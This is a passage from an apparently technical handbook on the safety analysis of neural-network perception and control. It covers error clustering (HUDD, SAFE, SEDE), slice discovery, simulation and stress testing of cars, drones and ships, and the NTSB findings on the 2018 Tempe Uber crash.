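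In one of the handbook's aircraft examples, an automatic brake may stop working during landing because its anti-skid function briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero, which the controller treats as a standstill. Analysts can find this scenario without running the system because they know that rule. A trained network may have learned a similar shortcut, but analysts cannot look it up and so cannot find the scenario in the same way.

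The defenders are therefore right about which hazards the system has, but they do not explain how a particular network contributes to them. The original car had the same problem on a smaller scale, because analysts already could not inspect how its detector worked. End-to-end training makes more of the system impossible to inspect and removes some of the places where a designer could have added a check. This is a safety argument for keeping separate modules where the makers have a choice.

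On this evidence, it is worth extending the control loop diagram to include drivers, pilots and the people who train the model. Extending it into the network itself makes sense only where someone has shown that a part of the network does an identifiable job. Otherwise, the arrows between layers are guesses. To learn why the network misses a man carrying plywood, engineers have to run it on many images and see what the misses have in common.

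## Grouping a trained model's errors to find their causes

Engineers can run a trained network on thousands of labelled images and collect the ones it gets wrong. They usually summarize the results as a single accuracy figure, which can hide a dangerous condition that is rare in the test data.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that estimates where a driver is looking. The network correctly classified 96.0% of 132,630 simulated images of eyes. But the simulator rarely produced a head turned fully to one side, with one eye barely visible. The network could fail on every such image with little effect on its overall accuracy, even though correct answers matter most for monitoring attention when the driver has turned away from the road.

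The remaining 4% came to 5,371 wrong answers. Someone looking through that many eye images could easily miss a dozen that have something in common. A program can first sort them into root-cause clusters, each containing errors that appear to share a cause. Because the program does not start from a list of suspected causes, a cluster can reveal a triggering condition that is missing from every guide-word table and control diagram.

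### Clustering by what the network responded to

Fahmy and colleagues developed their method, HUDD, with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for car interiors. It assumes that errors with the same cause leave similar traces inside the network. To obtain the traces, HUDD works backwards from the network's answer and calculates how much each neuron contributed to it. If neuron *i* feeds neurons *k* in the next layer, its relevance is

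*R*ᵢ = Σₖ [ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ ] *R*ₖ,

where *a* is a neuron's activation, *w* is the weight of a connection (counting positive weights only), and *j* runs over all the neurons that feed *k*. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, they get 7.5 and 2.5. The relevance scores of a whole layer form a heatmap. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap of every layer for each image that the network got wrong.
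2. For each layer, measure the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images.
3. Start with each image in a cluster of its own, and keep merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
4. Keep the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.
5. Have engineers look at a few images from each cluster, for instance five, and name what they share.
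6. Collect new images without labels, select those closest to each cluster, and label only these.
7. Duplicate images from the smaller clusters until all clusters carry equal weight, then retrain the network on the old and new images together.

HUDD produced 16 clusters for the gaze network. In some of them the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network had eight classes for directions around the edge and none for the middle, so it could not give a correct answer. Fixing this error required a new class rather than more images. In two clusters from a network that classifies head positions, the faces showed white teeth, which were not visible in any training image.

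To check the clusters, Fahmy and colleagues listed simulator settings that would probably cause errors, such as a head turned fully to one side. A cluster passed if its images varied little in one of these settings and lay close to a listed value. The pass rate was 87% for gaze, 88% for head position and 57% for a network that decides whether an eye is open. These figures measure how many clusters make sense, but not how many causes HUDD missed. The same group later found that the clusters covered only 71%, 60% and 50% of the listed values, although they had written in the paper's summary that HUDD identified all the distinct causes.

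### Clustering by what the pictures look like

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a company may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SAFE, which replaces the heatmaps with features from a different network that other researchers had trained to recognise everyday objects. SAFE turns each misclassified image into 512 numbers and compresses these to 256. It then groups the images with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm with two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with enough neighbours within the distance forms the core of a cluster, which grows through any neighbours that are also cores. DBSCAN discards isolated images as noise.

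SAFE is much faster than HUDD. For the gaze network, SAFE extracted the features in about three minutes, while HUDD took over an hour to compute the heatmaps. SAFE's clusters also covered more of the listed values: 92% for gaze, 80% for head position and 64% for open eyes. The last figure may understate SAFE's performance, since the missing values all concern the direction of gaze, which matters little for whether an eye is open. One drawback is that SAFE's features also describe things in a picture that had no influence on the network's output.

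The table compares the two methods on six networks. SAFE's cluster counts are medians of ten runs, except for facial landmarks. The last column gives the better of two simpler ways of choosing the same number of images to label.

| Task | Clusters, HUDD | Clusters, SAFE | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After SAFE | After simpler selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | 16 | 25 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
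| Open or closed eyes | 14 | 26 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| Head position | 17 | 24 | 44.1% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 71 | 64 | 45.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 73.8% |
| Glasses or none | 14 | 2 | 84.1% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 9 | 81.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 92.7% |

Most of the improvement from retraining came from having more images. Choosing those images by cluster added between 0.3 and 5.3 percentage points (last column). These figures probably overstate the benefit of clustering, because both methods chose new images that resembled errors in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set.

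HUDD sorted the errors of the network that detects glasses into 14 clusters, while SAFE sorted them into 2. The number of clusters therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and should not be reported as the number of causes.

Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret the clusters by asking 19 doctoral students what the images in a cluster had in common. Their answers were correct 89% of the time when they saw five images and 74% when they saw fifteen, though the difference could be due to chance. But the students ticked answers on a list that included the correct one, and an engineer looking for a condition nobody has thought of has no such list.

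*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) later compared 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms. This time the researchers created the failures themselves, for instance through poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so they knew every cause. The best combinations recovered 96.7% of the causes, and on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause. They also worked when a cause accounted for less than a tenth of the failures. This is the best evidence that clustering can separate causes, although natural errors may be harder to sort than errors produced one cause at a time.

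### Turning a cluster into a readable condition

An engineer who looks at a cluster may notice that all the heads are turned and overlook that the light always comes from one side. SEDE, described by Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, uses a simulator to write the condition down. It starts from HUDD's clusters of real photographs and runs three searches for each cluster:

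1. Find simulator settings that produce varied images belonging to the cluster.
2. Near each of these, find an image on which the network fails.
3. Near each failure, find an image that the network gets right.

A rule-learning program then compares the settings of the failures and the successes. The resulting rule might be that the network fails when the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. Without the successes, the program might include eye colour in the rule just because the search happened to produce many blue-eyed faces.

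Fahmy and colleagues tried SEDE on two networks for head position and one for facial landmarks. HUDD had found 31 clusters, and the simulators could reproduce 27 of them. The researchers dropped one of these because they could not generate failures for it; the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. For 25 of the remaining 26, the network did significantly worse on simulated images that met the cluster's condition than on random ones. In the clearest case, accuracy fell from 87% to 6%. The conditions therefore describe weaknesses on simulated faces, but the researchers did not test them on new photographs.

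Retraining with images generated from the conditions raised accuracy on real photographs by 4.5, 6.1 and 18.7 percentage points, at least 6 points more than the best alternative. The largest gain needs a caveat because both head-position networks were trained on real photographs of one person and tested on photographs of one other person. The searches are also slow, taking an average of 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

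### Searching the whole test set for weak slices

A cluster of errors doesn't show how often the model fails on that kind of input, because it leaves out the cases the model got right. Sixty missed pedestrians in dark coats could be 60 out of 80 or 60 out of 6,000. Slice discovery methods search the whole test set, including the correct outputs, for slices, which are subsets that have an unusually high error rate and whose members share something people can name.

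Many of these methods group similar images, and someone must then work out what the images have in common. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) instead starts from properties that safety experts chose for the operational design domain, such as clothing colour or how much of a person is hidden. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, labels every pedestrian in the test set with these properties. A search program then ranks combinations of labels by their error rate and the number of pedestrians they cover. If the vision model being tested does poorly on half-hidden pedestrians in dark clothing, the developers know which images to collect.

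The labels are often wrong, however, especially for people who are far away or poorly lit. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction. Let *e*₁ be the error rate among people whom CLIP labels as wearing dark coats and *e*₀ the rate among the rest. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of these two groups that CLIP labels correctly. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the true error rate for dark coats is

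(*q* × *e*₁ − (1 − *p*) × *e*₀) / (*p* + *q* − 1).

An invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians shows how the correction works and how it can fail. CLIP labels 1,000 people as wearing dark coats and is right about 600 of them. It overlooks 450 dark coats among the other 9,000 people, so *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.95. If the detector misses 40% of the people in dark coats and 5% of the others, the observed miss rates are 26% in the labelled group and 6.75% in the rest. From these, the formula correctly gives 40% as the miss rate for people in dark coats.

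But CLIP tends to miss a dark coat in the same kind of image where the detector misses the person. Suppose the detector misses 30% of the people whose dark coats CLIP recognised and 90% of those whose dark coats CLIP missed. The observed rates are then 20% and 9.25%, and the formula gives 28%, but the true rate is 56%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the two kinds of mistake are sometimes related. They give a fuller formula for this case, but it requires a lot of manual labelling.

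Slices can also help choose which images to examine. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, weighted six conditions, including night, glare and pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles, and used the weights to select 200 of 1,000 street images. A small pedestrian detector missed someone under one of these conditions in 98.5% of the selected images, compared with 34.0% of a random selection.

Most of that difference arises because Hüger counts a miss only if the image meets one of the conditions. Only 366 of the 1,000 images do, so a random selection could be expected to reach 37% at most. The detector missed a larger share of pedestrians in the random selection (95.5%) than in the one meant to be harder (87.3%). This is probably because the tags for hidden, distant and crowded pedestrians came from the detector's own output, so that selection favoured images in which it had found someone.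 Hüger warns that such tags may share the detector's weaknesses.

More usefully, the protocol requires every result to be reported with the amount of evidence supporting it. Only two of the 1,000 images were taken at night or in low light, so the test provided almost no evidence about how the detector would handle the man at dusk.

### Coincidences

A search through many slices will find some that look weak by chance. Six properties with four possible values each give 1,544 combinations of values for up to three properties. Suppose 1,000 of these slices contain 50 pedestrians each, and the detector misses 5% of people regardless of their properties. About 12 of them will still show a miss rate of 14% or more.

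Engineers can guard against this by searching one half of the data for weak slices and checking them on the other half, where a chance result will rarely repeat. However, splitting the data may leave too few images of rare conditions in either half. For safety work, it is better to treat a small, suspicious slice as a reason to collect more images than to dismiss it because the result is not statistically significant.

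Benchmarks only partly show how often the slices a method finds are real. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares four methods on dcbench, a set of 886 test cases with known weak slices, and its own method had the highest precision. But every case contains a weak slice, so the benchmark cannot show how often a method would report one in a model that has none. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover whole-image classification, and adds one for individual objects. Pedestrian detection needs object-level benchmarks because a detector can find some people in an image and miss others.

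Even if a slice's high error rate recurs on new data, the feature its images share may not be causing the errors. If most of the people in dark coats were also walking in the rain, the coats may have nothing to do with the misses. To find out, engineers can change only the coat's colour in an image, or photograph people in light and dark coats on the same dry evening. Retraining with more images of dark coats is a weaker check, since adding random images also improves accuracy.

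### From a cluster to a hazard

The studies of HUDD, SAFE and SEDE test networks on their own, without the car around them. The researchers therefore leave it to safety engineers to decide whether a cluster matters. The size of a cluster is a poor guide, as these invented clusters from the braking car's detector show:

| Cluster | Errors | What the car does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses people more than 80 metres away | 400 | Detects them later, with enough room to brake | None at town speeds |
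| Reports reflections in shop windows as people | 90 | Brakes for nobody | The car brakes hard although its path is clear |
| Misses people in dark coats at dusk, 15 to 30 metres away | 12 | Does not brake while the misses continue | The car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path |

Twelve single images cannot show whether the misses continue from one frame to the next. The engineers have to return to the recordings and compare the length of each run of misses with the longest run the car can tolerate, a limit they can calculate with Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method. They also have to check whether the radar would have detected the person.

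Engineers then need to know how often the condition occurs on the road. SEDE describes conditions in readable terms, so an engineer can estimate how often, for example, a driver's face is both turned and in shadow. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 500 involves a dark coat at dusk, and in 20% of these the detector misses the pedestrian for too long. The car then depends on its radar or its driver in one encounter in 2,500. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliable the radar and driver are in the same conditions.

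We cannot estimate how often a condition occurs on the road from the test set. Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were uncommon in the 1,000 images, but their frequency there depends on how someone chose the images.

Attaoui and colleagues describe a cluster of errors that they consider harmless, in which a network for detecting children left behind in cars misclassifies child seats with a bag in them. They argue that these errors may be very common but cause only false alarms, whereas a wrong estimate of the driver's gaze could hide inattention. This is right for a single alarm, but a parent who gets one after every shopping trip may learn to ignore it, even when a child is in the seat. An analyst who had drawn the control loop would have included the parent and could notice this risk.

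Retraining is only one possible response to a cluster that contributes to a hazard. Attaoui and colleagues suggest adding radar if more images of full child seats do not help. If the detector misses people in dark coats, the car's makers could lower its speed at dusk or add a thermal camera. In each case, the makers should write a safety requirement for the condition, such as a maximum miss rate for people in dark coats at dusk, so that the next version of the detector has to pass the same test.

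### Errors that never reach a cluster

All these methods can group only errors that appear in the test data. For example, if the test set has no images of a man carrying plywood, no cluster can reveal errors on such images. SAFE's rule for choosing new images even excludes kinds of error that did not occur in the test set, because Attaoui and colleagues assume that the test set represents the real world. Clustering can also miss very rare errors that the test set does contain. In one example, ten images of an eye in an unusual position form a cluster if DBSCAN requires ten neighbours or fewer, but count as noise if it requires more. Engineers should therefore also look through the images discarded as noise.

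Wrong labels can hide errors from this analysis entirely. If the labellers and the detector both overlook a person, that error appears in neither the clusters nor the slice's error rate. For conditions that no recording contains, engineers have to produce new images by staging the scene, simulating it or altering existing images.

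## Tests of trained models in simulation and under disturbance

In a simulator, engineers can send a man carrying plywood across the road, or fly a drone through strong wind, without endangering anyone. Choosing what to simulate is difficult because a scene with ten properties and ten possible values for each has 10 billion variants, which would take more than 300 years to run at one per second. Engineers therefore test a coarse grid of conditions or use a program that searches for dangerous ones.

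### Grids of disturbances

In a grid test, engineers choose several disturbances, a few strengths of each and a few scenes, and run every combination. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026), in *PerturbationDrive*, describe a tool that alters a simulated car's camera images while the car drives. A steering error changes the next image, so small errors can add up in a way that a test on separate images would miss. They ran a lane-keeping neural network 2,450 times, once for each combination of 49 disturbances, five strengths and ten roads. The network could complete all ten roads without disturbances.

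Three assessors independently set the maximum strength of effects such as blur and fog by increasing each effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The tool keeps each effect just below that point, so a person could still have driven in any scene where the network fails. However, the assessors judged by eye, and an image that looks foggy to a person may differ from what a real camera records in fog.

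Testing a model across a grid of conditions can reveal how narrow its working range is. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested a controller that had learned the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. Its developers had reported 90.11% success under training conditions. In 1,152 trials that varied the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre and the thresholds for switching between its phases, the controller succeeded in 215, or 18.7%. In 299 trials the car turned less than 30 degrees. The 18.7% success rate depends on which combinations of conditions the testers chose.

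*Fail2Drive* (2026) is a set of simulated driving tests that pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, to isolate the effect of a single change.

### A drone in the wind

RL-STPA, the method of Senczyszyn and colleagues, combines disturbance tests with hazard analysis. Their simulated drone has to deliver a package in a forest. It must not fly faster than 15 metres per second or come within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. As in ordinary STPA, they began with losses and hazards, and the first hazard on their list is that the drone violates the minimum separation. They trained one network to fly the whole mission, using 20 million steps of trial and error. The method then has six steps:

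1. Divide the mission into phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.
2. List the unsafe control actions in each phase, such as avoiding an obstacle too late or too weakly.
3. Fly each phase separately, first without disturbances and then with wind, fog, sensor noise or delayed controls.
4. Study the flight paths to find out which unsafe actions occurred, and in which conditions.
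5. Turn the findings into limits on where the drone may fly and changes to its training.
6. Retrain the network and repeat the analysis until the drone meets the safety requirements.

The paper reports results for obstacle avoidance, with wind and tree arrangement as the disturbances. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point equally far beyond it. Each scenario had 20 flights. The last column, calculated from these counts, gives the highest true failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

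| Scenario | Successes in 20 flights | Success rate | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 22% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 65% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 | 90% | 28% |

If each flight fails with probability *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is still about 5% when *p* is 14%. For the scenario with one failure, the limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of no more than one failure falls to 5%:

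(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ = 0.05,

which gives a *p* of about 22%.

The test found a triggering condition, stronger wind, which almost certainly makes this controller worse. Chance would rarely produce a drop from 19 successes to 11, though it could easily explain the further drop from 11 to 8. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

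The results do not support their further conclusion that the controller is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, including wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Even if the true failure rate at that wind speed were 5%, a drone that has to pass ten trees would complete only about 60% of its flights. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need 299 flights without a failure.

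A larger sample would not fix how the tests count successes. With one tree and no wind, all 20 flights counted as successes, although the drone broke its separation limit. By the team's definition, the system had entered a hazardous state in the easiest scenario, so the controller did not meet its safety requirement at any wind speed. The team also limited its conclusion to obstacles that do not vary in size, a severe restriction for a drone that has to fly through a forest.

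Failed test episodes need as much scrutiny as successful ones. *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (2026) tested a controller that lands a small drone on a larger one in flight. The controller failed in nine of 2,000 simulated episodes (0.45%), and the true failure rate in the simulator could be up to about 0.8%. In some of the nine failures, there was no collision. A safety check had correctly paused the descent, and the testers counted the episode as a failure only because time ran out.

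Testing each phase separately can also miss failures caused by how the previous phase ended. In the tree test the drone always starts at the same distance, but in a complete mission it might arrive fast, tilted or off course. *FalconWing* (2025) reports ten real landings by a small aircraft with a learned controller, two of which failed. Both failures came after the controller took over with the nose pointing steeply down, and the video signal also flickered. Engineers who divide a mission into phases should therefore test each phase from the full range of states in which the previous one can end.

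Senczyszyn and colleagues responded to their results by adding training stages of 3 million steps each at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results of retraining to future work, so the paper does not show whether feeding failures back into training made the drone safer. A team that retrains a network in this way also has to repeat the calm-air tests, because the network may have become worse at something it used to do well.

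The drone's operators would also need a way to enforce the wind limit. The modelled drone has a laser scanner, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but no wind gauge. The operators would have to rely on forecasts or estimate the wind from the drone's movement, and either could be wrong among trees.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

Most scenes in a grid are harmless. Search-based testing uses the result of each simulation to choose the next scenes, much as a breeder selects plants. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested a driving system in a scene where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. A scene *x* has three values: the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk, and the walking speed. If *d*ₜ(*x*) is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at time *t*, the search tries to minimise

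*F*(*x*) = minₜ *d*ₜ(*x*).

A second objective favours scenes in which the car is moving fast. The search uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Spread 20 scenes over the permitted range of values.
2. Simulate each scene and calculate its objectives.
3. Choose pairs of parent scenes, favouring the more dangerous ones.
4. Combine the parents' values, for instance the car's speed from one and the walking speed from the other, and change some of them at random.
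5. Simulate the new scenes and select the next population of 20.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the time is up, then list every scene in which the moving car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian.

Accurate simulation is slow, so Sorokin and colleagues used two simulators. The detailed one models the laser scanner and the physics of the car, while the simple one gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles. SimFusion predicts whether the two would agree on a scene, and runs the detailed simulator unless agreement is likely. The table gives averages over six searches of three hours each. Sorokin and colleagues checked all failures in the detailed simulator and grouped similar ones into clusters.

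| Method | Scenes evaluated | Confirmed failures | Failure clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Detailed simulator, with a model that predicts some results | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

For hazard analysis, the last column matters more than the number of failures. The method in the third row found 164 failures and the detailed simulator alone found 76, but most of the 164 were variations of a few types, so an analyst would learn more from the 76.

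The simple simulator is poor at predicting failures in the detailed one. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenes for this driving system and 62.3% for another, but mainly on harmless scenes. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenes. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the pedestrian scenes that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. They write that the simple simulator misses failures more often than it reports false ones, although the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply the opposite. Either way, a team shouldn't treat a pass in a simple simulator as evidence of safety.

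A search also depends on an objective that improves steadily as a scene approaches failure. Distance to the pedestrian works well when the car brakes slightly too late, because each small change to the scene brings the car a little closer. It works badly for a man carrying a sheet of plywood, if the car stops at a comfortable distance until the sheet is large enough for the detector to label him a road sign, and then doesn't brake at all. The earlier results give the search no reason to try larger sheets. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when nobody knows where the failures are, and warns that testing only the hardest tasks may not be enough.

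Engineers can search over disturbances and scenes together. Leonhard and colleagues used their 2,450 runs to rank the disturbances by how much they degraded the car's driving. This ranking lets a genetic algorithm vary the type of disturbance gradually, just as it can vary the curvature of the road.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

The worst scene a search finds may be too far-fetched to matter. A pedestrian who waits behind a van and leaps out at exactly the wrong moment will defeat almost any car. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time *t* and *s*ₜ the state of the simulation, the objective is

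maximise ∏ₜ *P*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the last state is a failure.

In practice the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking. Suppose random noise affects four successive distance readings, and two possible noise sequences would each make the car hit someone. In the first, one reading is wrong by six standard deviations and the others are exact. In the second, all four are wrong by two. For normally distributed noise, the logarithm of the probability density falls by half the square of each deviation, so the first sequence loses 18 and the second loses 8. Engineers should worry about the second because it is about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as likely.

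To find such sequences, engineers usually train a second program, called the agent, by trial and error:

1. Define what counts as a failure, what the agent may disturb, and how probable each disturbance is.
2. Start a simulated encounter. At each step, the agent chooses a disturbance and the system under test responds.
3. Reward the agent with log *P*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at each step, so that unlikely disturbances cost more.
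4. If the run ends in a failure, add no further penalty. If it ends safely, subtract a penalty for how far it was from a failure.
5. After a batch of runs, adjust the agent so that it makes the choices with higher rewards more often.
6. Repeat, and give the likeliest failures to the engineers.

Adaptive stress testing comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The testers looked for the most likely near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They reported their findings to the developers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, notes that stress tests give no guarantees because they do not cover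 every scenario.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to a ship with automatic collision avoidance. Their agent steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. It can choose a new waypoint only when a ship reaches the previous one, and each turn is limited to 30 degrees, because earlier agents with continuous control made the ships chase their target unrealistically. After 10 million training steps, an agent with a memory of earlier observations caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic cases, and a similar agent without memory did so in 58.

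The agent was trained on these same 100 cases. The 68% is not a collision rate for ships at sea, because the agent's reward includes a bonus for steering towards an interception, which real captains try to avoid. Sitorus and colleagues discourage sudden changes of course by assuming that small changes are likelier than large ones, but the likelihood of the sequences they find depends on that assumption. An analyst would also have to check whether any avoidance system could have prevented each collision, since an unavoidable collision is little evidence of a fault in the system being tested.

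The same caution applies to sensor noise. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used adaptive stress testing on the driving software of a commercial truck, adding noise to the software's observations until the truck hit a nearby vehicle. The testers chose a noise distribution meant as an upper bound on the real perception system's noise, which they did not measure. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the most likely failure under an assumed distribution may not be the most likely on the road, especially if real errors persist from one frame to the next and the assumed ones do not.

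### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, write that a simulator creates false confidence when it misses failures that happen in reality, and a false alarm when it reports failures that do not. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or the output of perception systems, while only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported how often systems passed tests or had to be disengaged. Researchers therefore know much more about whether simulated sensor data resemble real data than about whether simulated and real tests give the same result.

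Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared verdicts directly. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator built to match. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track but software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. One driving system was a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The other had separate modules and found obstacles with a laser sensor. On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time in every kind of test. The harder cases came out differently:

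| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The same network produced a false alarm on one course and false confidence on another. One plausible reason for the false alarm is that the network was trained on real camera images, so the simulator's images were themselves a distribution shift. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator probably did not reproduce the visual differences that caused the network's errors.

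When the researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The system's failures therefore came from perception, and they did not show up in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

The tests had few runs, and a model car in a room differs greatly from a truck on a motorway. Still, five failures out of five against none is unlikely to be chance, and one such case is enough to show that a failure in simulation need not recur outside it. The match between mixed reality and reality is promising, because engineers can place a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car without endangering anyone. A larger trial is needed to confirm the match, since with three or eight runs per condition it could be partly luck.

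In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, engineers similarly said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. Lighting, shadows and reflections are particularly hard to reproduce. For the braking car, a simulation can therefore give fairly good evidence about whether the car stops in time once the detector reports a pedestrian, but much weaker evidence about whether the detector will report a man in a dark coat.

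### From possible to frequent

A failure in a test proves that the system can fail in the simulated conditions. If engineers then reproduce the failure on a test track, they know it can happen in reality too. They cannot determine from either result how often it will happen, because that also depends on how often the conditions occur.

The drone's results illustrate the difference. Averaged over the five wind levels with one tree, it failed in 22% of flights. But suppose that 90% of its encounters with trees take place in wind of no more than 2.25 metres per second, 8% at about 4.5 and 2% at about 9. With the observed failure rates, the drone would fail in

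0.90 × 0% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 45% = 1.3%

of encounters. This figure is fragile, because nine tenths of the encounters fall in conditions where the team saw no failures in 40 flights. If the true failure rate there were 5%, the total would be 5.8%, and a drone with that rate would still complete 40 such flights without a failure about 13% of the time. To estimate how often the drone will fail, the team would therefore have to spend most of its extra flights on calm air, whereas a search for failures would concentrate on strong wind. And all of these rates come from a simulator, so the team would also need real flights to check them.

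Weather records can show how often the wind reaches 9 metres per second, but there are no comparable records of how often men carry plywood across roads at dusk. The car's makers can still act on a simulated collision with one. They don't need to know how often this happens to see that a rule which discards radar echoes based on the detector's output is dangerous, and changing the rule takes little work.

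## Hazards recorded in deployed systems

Accidents, recalls and user reports show what has gone wrong in real use, including combinations of events that nobody thought to list or simulate. They are most useful when investigators can work out why a system behaved as it did. The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is still one of the best-documented cases involving driverless cars.

### Six seconds in Tempe

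Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 10 p.m. when an experimental car hit her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recorded data. The driving system reported no faults during the trip. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away:

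| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
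| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. This was a perception error, but the paths in the last column were also wrong because the system was designed to discard her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. After a change of class it had only one position and could not calculate a speed, so it treated her as stationary. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" then lasted a few tenths of a second, the system predicted that she would travel along her lane. It did not predict in either case that she would keep walking towards the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's positions when its class changes, which does not require a better classifier.

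The requirements also had a gap. The system did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and NTSB concludes that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because NTSB also explains that the system might have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured velocity if it had kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

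Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly so that they would watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them on test drives. However, Uber did not require its prediction software to account for them.

### The limits on braking

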